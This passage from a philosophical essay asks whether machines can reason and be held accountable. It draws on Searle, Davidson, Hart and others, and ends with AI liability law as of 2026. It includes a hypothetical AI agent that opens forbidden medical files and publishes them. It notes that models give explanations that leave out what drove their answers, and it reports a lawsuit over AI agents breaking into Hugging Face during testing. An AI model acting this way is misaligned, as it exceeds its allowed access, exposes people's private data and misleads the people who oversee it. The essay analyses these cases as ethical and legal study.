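The comparison with the student works when the tool supplies the method. If she types in an integral and copies out the result, the credit belongs to whoever wrote the software. But if she writes her own program to solve an unfamiliar problem, she has to understand the problem, and the computer only does the calculation. The situation of the models that Koplow and colleagues tested closely resembles this second case, since their problems were new and each model had to write its own program. It is reasonable to credit the network with devising the method and the whole system with carrying it out reliably. ARC Prize similarly describes the result of the test in which Astra wrote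 code as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A user can also ask a model to answer as a devoted reader of horoscopes would, and it will produce bad arguments for moving one's savings. The network has done what the user asked, so these arguments are not lapses on its part, just as the adult who says 54 to test a child has not made a mistake. We therefore need to know what the user asked for to judge whether an answer is a failure of reasoning.

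A claim that a model can or cannot reason about something is incomplete unless it specifies the model's memory, tools and instructions. There is good reason to think Astra can discover the rules of unfamiliar games when its reasoning is preserved. If it ignored an observation of a kind it had often used correctly, and the harness had not hidden that observation, calling the lapse irrational would mean more than that the output was wrong. But the evidence is narrow because, as ARC Prize points out, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of what people reason about has neither.

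## Could a machine reason well and still not be a rational agent?

Games with fixed rules don't test most human reasoning. Suppose engineers build a machine, the adviser, that can do this reasoning too. It talks to the horoscope reader every week for a year. It compares the column's predictions with what happened, and drops a claim when she points out that the source was a forgery. It notices its own arithmetic mistakes and teaches her son why 7 × 8 cannot be 54. It reasons just as well about contracts, family quarrels and broken boilers, and passes every behavioural test anyone devises.

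Some philosophers would still class the adviser with the stone. They think that, despite its good behaviour, it would lack something that reasoning requires, such as meaning, self-consciousness, purposes of its own or experience.

### Do its words mean anything to it?

John Searle devised the Chinese room as an objection to claims about programs such as Roger Schank's, which answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers know he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this, and Schank's program could also give such answers.

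In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass some back. Unknown to him, the writing includes a story about a hamburger, the new symbols are questions about the story, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He has everything a program could give him, yet he doesn't know what the story is about. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because programs deal only with the shapes of symbols and do not supply intentionality, the property by which a thought or word is about something.

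Some critics answer that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

This reply assumes that no part of a person can understand what the person does not. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) note in *How LLMs Might Think*, for another purpose, that seeing requires inferences about the objects in front of us, which the visual system makes and the person does not. This casts doubt on the assumption, because if inference can go on inside someone without being his own, perhaps understanding can too. The comparison doesn't show that the memorised rules produce understanding, and Searle fairly complains that his critics' only evidence of it is the good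 answers.

Other critics wanted to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that some of his symbols might come from the camera and others might move the arms without his knowing it. He adds that by adding causal relations with the world, these critics have already conceded that matching symbols is not enough.

Davidson thought such relations were essential. His essay *Turing's Test* (1990), reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), discusses a simplified version of the test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with one object and decides whether it thinks. Sensible answers in good English show that some thought lies behind them, but it may be the programmer's. To find out what the object means, if anything, the interrogator has to see how its words depend on things they can both observe.

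He also needs to know something about its past. Davidson borrows an example from Hilary Putnam about a person who has met only "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this person first sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because his word applies to cogs. A computer that has met neither animal might produce the same sentence because its programmers equipped it to. Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything by it.

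If lightning struck a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produced an exact physical copy of Davidson, the copy would greet his friends and seem to remember them. Davidson accepted that, on this view, the copy would have no thoughts because it would have no history. This is especially hard to believe about arithmetic. The copy would correct someone who said that 7 × 8 is 54 as readily as Davidson would, and it is unclear what past encounter with the number 56 it would need to have thoughts about it.

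Davidson requires that a thought about dogs should "somehow" trace back to real ones. A language model may meet this requirement indirectly, since many of the people who wrote its training text had seen dogs. But Davidson also says that nobody understands a language without numerous connections between its words and experience, and a model trained only on text has no experience of dogs. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) discusses the claim, which goes back to Aristotle, that thinking depends on sensing. He argues that a thinker without senses is possible in principle, though its thoughts would be limited.

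The adviser could probably satisfy Davidson anyway. He allows that an artefact might think if it resembled a person in important ways and had learned from contact with the world, and engineers could give the adviser cameras and let it learn about boilers from real ones. Searle also allows that machines can think, since he counts human beings as machines, but he requires causal powers equal to the brain's. He does not say which of the brain's powers matter, so nobody could check whether the adviser had them.

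Philosophers now have similar disputes about language models. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have a literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Grindrod disagrees, using Ruth Millikan's theory that a form of words is about something if it does its job by mapping onto the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if this gives the outputs a meaning, it does not show that the model has a mind, because the model need not perform the mapping intentionally.

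### Does it know why it believes what it does?

The adviser warns the horoscope reader about a salesman because the salesman earns a commission. For Christine Korsgaard, this would be reasoning only if the adviser were aware that the commission was its reason for distrusting him and could ask whether that reason was a good one. Matthew Boyle similarly holds that a person who believes something for a reason ordinarily knows what she believes and why, without having to observe herself. If each of the adviser's states merely caused the next, its belief about the commission would cause the warning without being the adviser's reason for giving it.

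Gottlieb and colleagues report a related claim by Paul Boghossian, that someone who infers a conclusion must take her premises to support it. This "taking" is something she does, which is why we can hold her responsible for reasoning poorly. Boghossian denies that it requires her to think about her own thoughts.

If taking premises to support a conclusion were a further belief, it would start a regress, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895. Someone who concludes that the ground is wet because she believes it rained last night would also have to believe that rain supports that conclusion. She would then have to take those two beliefs together to support it, which would need a third belief, and so on. Ryle's argument about the man who must choose a rule before he can rescue a swimmer has the same form. Taking is therefore more plausibly a readiness to treat the premises as support, for example by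 dropping the conclusion if they turn out to be false, which the adviser is ready to do.

Other accounts of inference don't require the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that the basic kind of inference happens when a rule built into a mind leads from one thought to another because of their structure. The thinker need not reflect on the rule, and the rule may be a bad one. Cameron Buckner gives the example of lions that have learned that a giraffe, normally too dangerous to hunt, is safe prey when it gets stuck in a sandy riverbed. On his account, a lioness makes an inference when she judges a new scene to be similar to earlier ones in which a giraffe was stuck.

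People's knowledge of their own grounds is also unreliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had chosen among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. So self-consciousness can't require an accurate account of one's grounds every time. Korsgaard's and Boyle's views require only a general capacity to consider one's grounds and revise them.

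The adviser can do everything that would normally show such a power. If someone says that it still isn't really aware of its grounds, we need to know what this awareness adds. It may be a further ability, which we could test for, or a kind of experience, in which case the objection is that the adviser is not conscious.

### Reasoning or association?

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational, meaning that they mostly respond correctly to their evidence, and that ChatGPT would not be rational if it thought. Gottlieb and colleagues explain that this is because ChatGPT's evidence would be about patterns of words, but its conclusions would be about the world. It would be like someone who infers that the ground is wet from the fact that "wet" often comes after "the ground is".

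Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an incorrect inference is still an inference, so if ChatGPT is irrational, it thinks. This is a version of the argument that people use against Russell.

Stoljar and Zhang see nothing to rule out a thinker that always responds wrongly to its evidence. Davidson gives a reason to rule it out, which is that we cannot ascribe beliefs to something whose every belief clashes with the rest. The weaker part of Stoljar and Zhang's argument is the claim that ChatGPT would be wrong so often. If most of the writers it learned from were honest and well informed, patterns in what they wrote are evidence about the world.

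Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that language models, if they think at all, think only by association. The word "salt" makes most people think of pepper, but they have not inferred pepper from salt, and no argument would break the connection. An association changes only through non-rational means, such as repeatedly encountering salt with something else. A model that thought only in this way would be non-rational, but unlike a stone, it would still think. Gottlieb and colleagues claim that a language model's transitions between thoughts, if it has any, change only in the ways associations do.

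A version of the chimpanzee experiment for language models could test this claim. If a model reliably changed its answer only when a remark discredited the clue it had relied on, even with unfamiliar kinds of clue, the change would be hard to describe as mere association. Astra's ability to revise its guesses about a game's rules already counts somewhat against the claim.

Two other papers argue from how the models work. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a language model generates text from probabilities and only appears to perform abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that reasons do not guide a model's outputs, because a mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes its operation. Keshet is right that picking a word at random isn't a choice. But a full description of the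 probabilities doesn't rule out reasoning, just as a full description of a bank's machinery doesn't rule out that a customer is overdrawn.

### Does anything matter to it?

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence "is that computers don't give a damn". *Why AI Can't Think*, a 2023 opinion article in RealClearBooks, develops this point. It argues that thought requires a thinker who has a reason for thinking and can tell what matters to her from what doesn't, and that chatbots have no purpose of their own.

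Davidson gives a more careful reason to doubt that a machine with a single goal wants anything. He says that to play chess, one must want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and this requires understanding rules and games in general. Ordinary desires also compete with other values and fade when repeatedly frustrated. In Davidson's view, nothing can have one desire without having many, so a chess computer does not literally want to win.

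This argument works better for action than for belief. The column's poor record is a reason to doubt its next prediction, whatever the reader or the adviser wants. But the reader needs an aim, such as keeping her savings, before the prediction gives her a reason to act. A machine that cared about nothing might therefore have rational beliefs and still not be a rational agent.

However, the adviser may have aims in the relevant sense. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people produced replies like a language model's, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative. Developers trained this aim into the model, but that does not make it theirs, just as a person's aims are her own even though her upbringing shaped them. Davidson's requirement that an agent have many aims that compete and change with experience is a better test. Someone might still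 insist that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel satisfaction or disappointment, but that again makes consciousness the real condition.

### Does reasoning require experience?

Searle believed that only beings capable of consciousness can have thoughts about anything. In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), the philosopher Declan Smithies argues that only conscious states can ultimately justify a belief. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. Smithies holds that this unconscious information does not justify them in believing that anything is there. On his view, a machine without experience would have no evidence to respond to.

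But blindsight patients lack more than the experience of seeing. They usually don't use the visual information until someone prompts them to guess, and they don't combine it freely with the other things they know. The adviser uses its information without prompting, combines it with other information and defends it. So the patients' cases don't show whether something with all these abilities would still need experience.

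People also seem to reason unconsciously sometimes, as when someone stops thinking about a crossword clue and the answer later occurs to them. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious. Smithies could reply that such reasoning starts from conscious evidence and ends in a conscious belief. His view is consistent, but it depends on a judgement about justification that his opponents do not share, and observing the adviser's behaviour would not settle that disagreement.

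### Is the right organisation enough?

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it and what it does. For example, seeing dark clouds can cause a belief that it will rain, which together with a desire to stay dry leads people to take umbrellas. A system made of any material can have beliefs and desires if its states are organised in the right way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to language agents, which combine a language model with things like a written memory and plans. It concludes that a wide range of theories imply that such systems can have beliefs and desires, because the sentences they store play the roles that everyday psychology gives to these states. It says psychofunctionalism is a possible exception, because that theory takes the roles from scientific psychology and may require internal workings more like ours.

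Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer best explains and predicts what it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that we already explain people and animals by what they think, want and intend, and they argue that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have these states. Davidson, also an interpretationist, agreed with Turing that a human interpreter's judgement is the only test of thought, but objected that Turing's test hid too much of the evidence.

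Interpretationists disagree about what evidence an interpreter may use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson, who allowed only behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed all the physical facts, which for a neural network would include its parameters and internal activity.

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks each one up. It could pass any typed test of that length, but it would reason no more than a phrase book does. Functionalists can deny that it reasons because of how it is organised, and Lewis's interpreter could notice the stored list, but an interpreter who saw only the conversation could not. Nobody could build such a machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about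 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that did as well would need a more efficient way to work out its answers, so its success would be good evidence about its organisation.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism credits too many artificial systems with mental states. One remedy is to require more of the internal states themselves, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes that a state counts as a belief only if such states are mostly true, fit together, occur across different subjects and help to produce what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that current models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but they find the evidence about the models' dispositions to act inconclusive.

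It is also unclear what the believer would be. *Position* (2025) argues that agents built on language models struggle to satisfy any standard criterion of agency because they lack a settled identity. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the trained network or the hardware. He credits this entity with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that he defines quasi-belief as interpretationists define belief, but offers this only as a definition of the new term. Researchers can then describe what a model does without agreeing on whether it really believes anything. One could likewise call the adviser quasi-rational, but its critics could all accept that and still deny that it is rational.

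### Who else would the arguments exclude?

A condition on rationality is suspect if it also excludes beings that plainly reason.

| Condition | Newborn | Chimpanzee | Adult it might exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's causal powers | Meets it | Meets it | None |
| Language and a history of contact with the world | Fails | Fails | Davidson's swamp copy |
| Awareness of one's grounds as grounds | Fails | Probably fails | Someone with advanced dementia |
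| Ends of one's own | Meets it | Meets it | Someone whom illness has left indifferent to everything |
| Experience | Probably meets it | Meets it | Someone in a permanent coma |

A condition can exclude newborns, who do not yet have a power of reason to misuse, but excluding a four-year-old who can argue about whose turn it is would be a serious objection to it. Davidson avoids this objection by treating thought as a matter of degree in a developing child, but he accepts that chimpanzees have no beliefs. Rorty (2005), in a review of *Problems of Rationality*, explains that Davidson distinguished the ability to tell kinds of things apart, which animals share, from having concepts of those kinds. That distinction has become harder to apply since the experiment with the stone and the leaf, because the chimpanzees did more than tell the two objects apart.

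Korsgaard also accepts that chimpanzees are non-rational, though she calls them intelligent. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she resists grouping infants or severely impaired adults with them. A human being who has lost the use of reason still belongs to a kind that lives by reasoning, and can't live well without it, whereas a chimpanzee can. This explains why we treat a person with dementia differently from a chimpanzee, but it doesn't make that person able to weigh a horoscope. The adviser belongs to no species with a normal way of life, so we would have to judge it by what it can do itself.

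An adult who has become indifferent to everything through illness may still see that 54 is the wrong answer. Anyone who claims that all reasoning requires having goals has to deny this. It is more plausible that acting for reasons requires having goals than that all reasoning does.

Searle's condition excludes none of these living beings. He credits apes, monkeys and dogs with minds because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He says we would treat a robot that behaved like a person the same way, until we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour. For him, learning this is like learning that a timer controls the light in a colleague's office. But the timer turns on the light whether or not she is there, so the light is no longer evidence that she is. Discovering a program would undermine the evidence of the adviser's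 reasoning only if running it were an alternative to reasoning, and functionalists think that running the right program is one way to reason.

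## Does a capacity for rationality make a machine accountable for what it does?

If the adviser can reason, it can also reason badly. It may overlook a clause in a contract it has read, and the horoscope reader may lose her savings as a result. She will want to know whose fault that is. The adviser's capacity for reason seems relevant, because we don't usually blame anyone for failing to do something they couldn't do. But that capacity hardly seems enough, since four-year-olds can reason and we don't put them on trial.

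### The boy and the knot

Ryle discusses fault in the chapter on the will in *The Concept of Mind*. In his example, a boy who should have tied a reef-knot unintentionally ties a granny-knot, which slips more easily. To decide whether this was his fault, we first find out whether he knew how to tie a reef-knot. Good evidence would be that he had practised it and usually got it right, or that he is ashamed of this knot and corrects it without help. We then find out whether anything prevented him, such as panic, numb fingers or someone forcing his hand. If he knew how and nothing prevented him, he would have tied the knot properly had he paid more attention, so the mistake was his fault.

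Ryle contrasts him with a boy who arrives late for school. This boy left home at the usual time and caught his usual bus, but it broke down, and he ran the rest of the way. His lateness was not his fault, because he did everything he could.

A failure is someone's fault, then, if

1. she had the capacity to do better,
2. nothing prevented her from using it, and
3. she did not use it.

The answer to Russell's joke has much the same structure. Ryle applies his account to reasoning as well as to knots. A pupil is at fault for a slip in mental arithmetic on the same grounds as for a slip on paper.

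He also denies that physical laws excuse anyone. Billiard balls obey the laws of mechanics, but we still praise and criticise the player, who could not plan a shot if the balls moved at random. If he is right, we cannot excuse a machine merely because its circuits obey physical laws.

In a passage that Bäckström and Gustafsson quote, Ryle says we reserve the word "intelligent" for "the persons responsible for their performances". Here "responsible" need only mean that the credit or criticism belongs to the performer and not to a trainer or clockmaker, so it doesn't follow that anything with an intelligent capacity is accountable for what it does. The boy's knot is his fault in this sense even if he tied it for practice and undid it a minute later. If he had promised to secure a neighbour's boat and it drifted away, the neighbour could also demand an explanation and perhaps make him pay for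 the damage.

### Criticism, justification and blame

We can criticise someone as irrational, ask her to justify herself, or blame and punish her. Only the last two hold her accountable in the sense defined at the start. David Shoemaker draws a related distinction in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), arguing that people with conditions such as dementia or psychopathy can be responsible in one way but not in another.

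Suppose the keeper of an ape sanctuary has a filing cabinet that nobody else may open. It holds the staff's medical notes, the feeding schedule and a tin of nuts. The keeper moves the schedule and the nuts to the kitchen while a volunteer, her four-year-old daughter and a chimpanzee watch, and then records the move in a log for the AI agent that manages the sanctuary's files.

The volunteer, the child, the chimpanzee and the AI agent had all learned that the cabinet or its scanned files were off limits. Later, the volunteer wants the schedule, so she opens the cabinet anyway and leaves the medical notes on the visitors' counter. On other days, the child and the chimpanzee do the same while looking for nuts. The AI agent, looking for the schedule, opens the scanned notes and copies them to the visitors' web page.

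Looking in the cabinet was irrational if they had good evidence that what they were looking for was elsewhere and were able to use that evidence. This criticism doesn't depend on the medical notes. If the schedule had still been in the cabinet, opening it would have been an efficient way to find it, but still wrong. A person can therefore be irrational or blameworthy without being both.

When the keeper asks the volunteer why she opened the cabinet, the keeper expects her to justify the act as well as explain it. "I was curious" only explains it. The volunteer has to understand that the keeper wants a reason other people could accept, and be ready to admit it if she has none. Her answer must also have some connection with why she acted, or she is only inventing a defence.

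Blame involves more than this. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson connected it with attitudes such as resentment, which we feel towards people who show us ill will or indifference. We largely suspend these attitudes towards very young children, whom we manage or teach instead. The staff might resent the volunteer for treating their privacy as unimportant, but it would be odd for them to resent the chimpanzee.

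### What blame requires

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the connection between capacity and blame with a story about a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning that it was his job. His drunkenness was responsible for the wreck, meaning that it was the cause, although he blamed the storms. A court held him responsible, meaning that he was liable to punishment. The doctors said he was responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane.

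The doctors found what Hart calls capacity-responsibility, the ability to understand what law or morality requires, to deliberate and decide about those requirements, and to act on the decision. He thought it unfair to punish people who lacked these capacities or a fair opportunity to use them. Hart's account applies Ryle's two questions about the boy to rules of conduct.

Hart also applied them to carelessness. To decide whether the volunteer was negligent, we ask whether a reasonable person would have put the notes away, and then whether she was capable of doing so. If a sudden seizure had left her confused, she would have fallen below the reasonable person's standard without deserving blame.

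These capacities go well beyond remembering where the nuts are. The child knows that her mother has forbidden the cabinet, but she has little idea why medical notes are private, and her self-control is poor. In England and Wales, nobody under ten can be guilty of a crime. Children can reason years before they turn ten, so the capacity for reason is not enough for criminal responsibility there.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give a more detailed theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They imagine a learner who steers right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor would have made the car turn right whatever she did, but he never had to touch the controls. She could not have made the car go left, yet she is responsible for steering right because she did it for her own reasons. They conclude that responsibility depends on how the process that actually produced an action responds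 to reasons. Ryle instead asks whether the agent could have done better.

On their theory, the process must recognise reasons in a regular pattern that other people can understand. If the volunteer thought a £100 fine was a good reason to leave the cabinet alone, but a £1,000 fine was not, we could not make sense of her. Some of the reasons must also be moral. A clever animal or a psychopath may see what will bring punishment without seeing why anyone else's interests matter.

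Fischer and Ravizza demand much less for reacting to reasons. In at least one possible situation where the person has sufficient reason to act differently, the process must lead her to do so for that reason. They set the standard low because weak-willed people are often blameworthy. The volunteer, for example, may see clearly that she should stop and still carry on. In their view, a process that can react to one reason can react to any.

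Alfred Mele objected to the theory with the example of a man whose fear of open spaces keeps him at home even on his daughter's wedding day, although he would run out if the house caught fire. Because he would respond to that one reason, the theory seems to imply that he is responsible for missing the wedding. This is too harsh, and a single possible reaction would be even weaker evidence that a machine is accountable. A better test would be how reliably a machine's behaviour changes in response to reasons, and over how wide a range of them.

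Applied to the cabinet, these conditions give the following results:

| | Criticism for looking in the wrong place | Demand to justify opening the cabinet | Blame for exposing the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Fair, if she remembered the move | Fair, since she can defend herself or admit she was wrong | Fair, unless something prevented her from doing better |
| Four-year-old | Fair, if she can usually keep track of such moves | Useful mainly for teaching her to give reasons | Unfair beyond a mild telling-off |
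| Chimpanzee | Fair, if it usually searches where it last saw food | Pointless, since it cannot take part | Unfair, since nothing shows that it grasps why the notes matter |
| AI agent | Fair, if it had read the log and usually uses such entries | Useful, if the keeper can check its answer | Unproven |

The AI agent is hard to classify because it can talk about privacy far better than the child can. It may write an excellent paragraph on why medical notes are confidential and apologise for having copied them. But language models sometimes omit from their explanations what actually changed their answers, so the keeper should not rely on the paragraph. She could give the agent many similar tasks that differ only in whether the staff have agreed to publication. If it published the notes equally often either way, consent would play no part in what it does, whatever it wrote about consent.

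An agent that passed this test might still fail another of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, that the process must be the agent's own. This condition is meant to excuse someone whose brain a scientist has secretly altered. In their view, a person makes a process her own by coming to see herself, on good evidence, as the source of what she does and as a fair target for praise and blame. Children learn to see themselves this way partly because their parents start treating them this way. Whether training is more like an upbringing or like the scientist's interference depends partly on whether the agent can, for good reasons, reject some of what it learned, as the horoscope reader can reject her father's saying. If developers trained a model to apologize, its apology doesn't show that the model can do this.

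### The chimpanzee who could not bear duties

An American court has treated accountability as a condition for having rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, asked the New York courts to release Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner, Patrick Lavery, kept him in a cage. It applied for habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding a person, so the judges had to decide whether Tommy was a legal person, meaning someone who can hold legal rights.

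In December 2014 an appeals court ruled that he was not. The judges reasoned that society grants rights in return for duties, and that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for what they do. They acknowledged in a footnote that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but said that humans collectively have this ability.

In May 2018 New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that decision but criticised the earlier reasoning. He wrote that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, yet nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for their baby or for a parent with dementia. He added that a chimpanzee is certainly not just a thing, even if it is arguable whether it is a person. In 2022 the same court voted five to two against releasing an elephant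 called Happy from the Bronx Zoo, and the majority again said that animals cannot take on legal duties.

Fahey's criticism is convincing. A baby has a right not to be locked up because confinement would harm it, whether or not it could obey a court order. The footnote about human beings collectively does not explain why a chimpanzee's interest in freedom should count for less. Even if the footnote's reasoning works for rights, nobody would apply it to blame and prosecute a baby on the ground that human beings in general can obey the law.

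The 2014 reasoning also has the strange implication that an AI agent able to understand and carry out legal duties would meet the condition Tommy failed, although Tommy could suffer in his cage and the agent might feel nothing. It makes more sense to treat the capacity to be harmed as relevant to rights, and the capacity to understand and follow requirements as relevant to accountability.

### Is anyone responsible for what a learning machine does?

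If the sanctuary's AI agent is not accountable, the obvious alternative is to blame the people who made it or used it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this is sometimes unfair too. In outline, his argument is:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot always do so, because it changes with experience.
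3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of what learning machines do.

Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers did not intend this, and the commander did not order it. Sparrow thought it made no sense to hold the aircraft responsible either, and he concluded it would be wrong to send such a weapon to war.

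The second premise is weaker than it looks. The owner of a savage dog can't predict whom it will bite or when, but he can predict that it will probably bite someone if let loose. A developer may likewise be unable to foresee a particular action and still know that an agent with broad access might enter systems it shouldn't. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least 80 other incidents. He calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor safeguards and oversight during testing. No court has yet decided whether he is right, but if he is, these cases leave no gap in responsibility.

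Some harms would remain that no reasonable developer could have foreseen. We might treat these as accidents that are nobody's fault, like the broken-down bus. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), doubts that people would accept this. When something that looks like an agent hurts them, they want to punish someone who deserves it, and if no one does, they may turn on a scapegoat. But this prediction about how people will feel does not show that anyone escapes blame they deserve.

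The law can also make someone pay without finding them at fault. This is one reason Hart separated liability from capacity. Many legal systems make manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, however careful the manufacturers were. Such rules help the victims, but we can't use them to decide whom to blame.

Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on human decisions. People choose whether to release a machine they cannot control, and they set the rules about who must answer for it. If developers knew in advance that they would be legally responsible for what their agents did, they could hardly complain later that this was unexpected. Such a rule would narrow the gap considerably, although a developer who accepts it may still be morally blameless for a particular accident.

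### Companies as accountable agents

Others question Matthias's third premise, that the machine is not responsible. Christian List points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that we already hold some non-human agents to account, namely companies and other organised groups.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit use a puzzle about voting to argue that blaming a company is not just a way of blaming the people in it. Suppose three directors of a car company agree that they should recall a model if its brakes are faulty and the fault is dangerous.

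| | Are the brakes faulty? | Is the fault dangerous? | Should we recall the cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers conflict, even though each director is consistent. To act coherently, the company needs a procedure for settling such conflicts. If it goes by the majority on the two reasons, it will recall the cars, although two of the three directors think it should not. That decision follows from the company's own position on the reasons, not from a count of the directors' opinions about the recall.

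Pettit had proposed in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between options that differ morally, can judge those options, and can control what it does in light of its judgment. A well-organised company can meet these conditions. List thinks an AI system could too, at least in principle. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents, or if someone else has agreed to accept liability.

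The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster shows why holding companies to account can matter. In 1987 the ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. But the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because English law at the time required prosecutors to prove that a senior individual was guilty. In 2007 Parliament closed this responsibility gap by creating a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which holds the organisation itself to account.

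The comparison supports List's claim that an accountable agent need not be human, but a company, unlike an AI system, contains people who can read a court's judgment, feel ashamed of what the company did and change its procedures. It also owns property it can use to pay damages. If the sanctuary's agent cannot understand why the notes were private, nobody inside it can do so for it. The people who can understand this work for the developer, which is usually a company that courts can already hold accountable.

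### Can anyone punish a machine?

Sparrow thought his aircraft could not be responsible because nobody could punish it. To punish someone is to make them suffer, he argued, and it is hard to see how a machine could suffer. Medieval courts were less strict about what could be held responsible, and in 1386 one in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow hanged for killing a child. The sow could suffer, but she could not have understood that she was being hanged for something she had done.

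Under Hart's definition, punishment must involve pain "or other consequences normally considered unpleasant", and authorities must impose it on an offender for breaking a rule. Companies feel no pain, but a fine frustrates their aims. If the sanctuary's agent had lasting aims, the keeper could also frustrate them by removing its access to the files. But if the agent were indifferent to losing access, the keeper would only have changed its job.

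Retraining the agent, perhaps with a punishment signal like the one in Turing's learning machines, might stop it from publishing medical notes again. A court that sends an offender to prison also hopes to change his behavior, but it tells him what he did wrong and gives him a chance to see that it was wrong. A training signal can change a machine without the machine understanding anything, just as a repairer can fix a faulty detector. Retraining is more than repair only if the machine can take the correction as a reason to act differently.

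It is also unclear what one would punish. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once. Deleting only the copy that published the notes would leave the others unchanged, and deleting them all would "punish" copies that had behaved well.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), suggest giving advanced AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits, mainly so that these systems would benefit from cooperating with people. A system with property would also have something to lose. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argue that punishing an AI system can be coherent but would have serious drawbacks, and that modest changes to the laws covering people and companies would usually work better.

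The objection is about punishment, but accountability also includes blame, and we blame people who died before anyone could punish them. If a machine understood what it had done and could have acted better, its immunity to punishment would not make it innocent, though it would be a reason to be careful about giving it power.

### The law in 2026

No country is known to treat an AI system as a legal person that someone could sue or prosecute. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed a letter opposing the idea, and the Commission never proposed it. The European Union instead extended its rules on defective products to software, including AI, for products sold after 9 December 2026. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have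 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

Companies have occasionally tried to shift responsibility to their software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense in a lawsuit that the system caused the harm autonomously.

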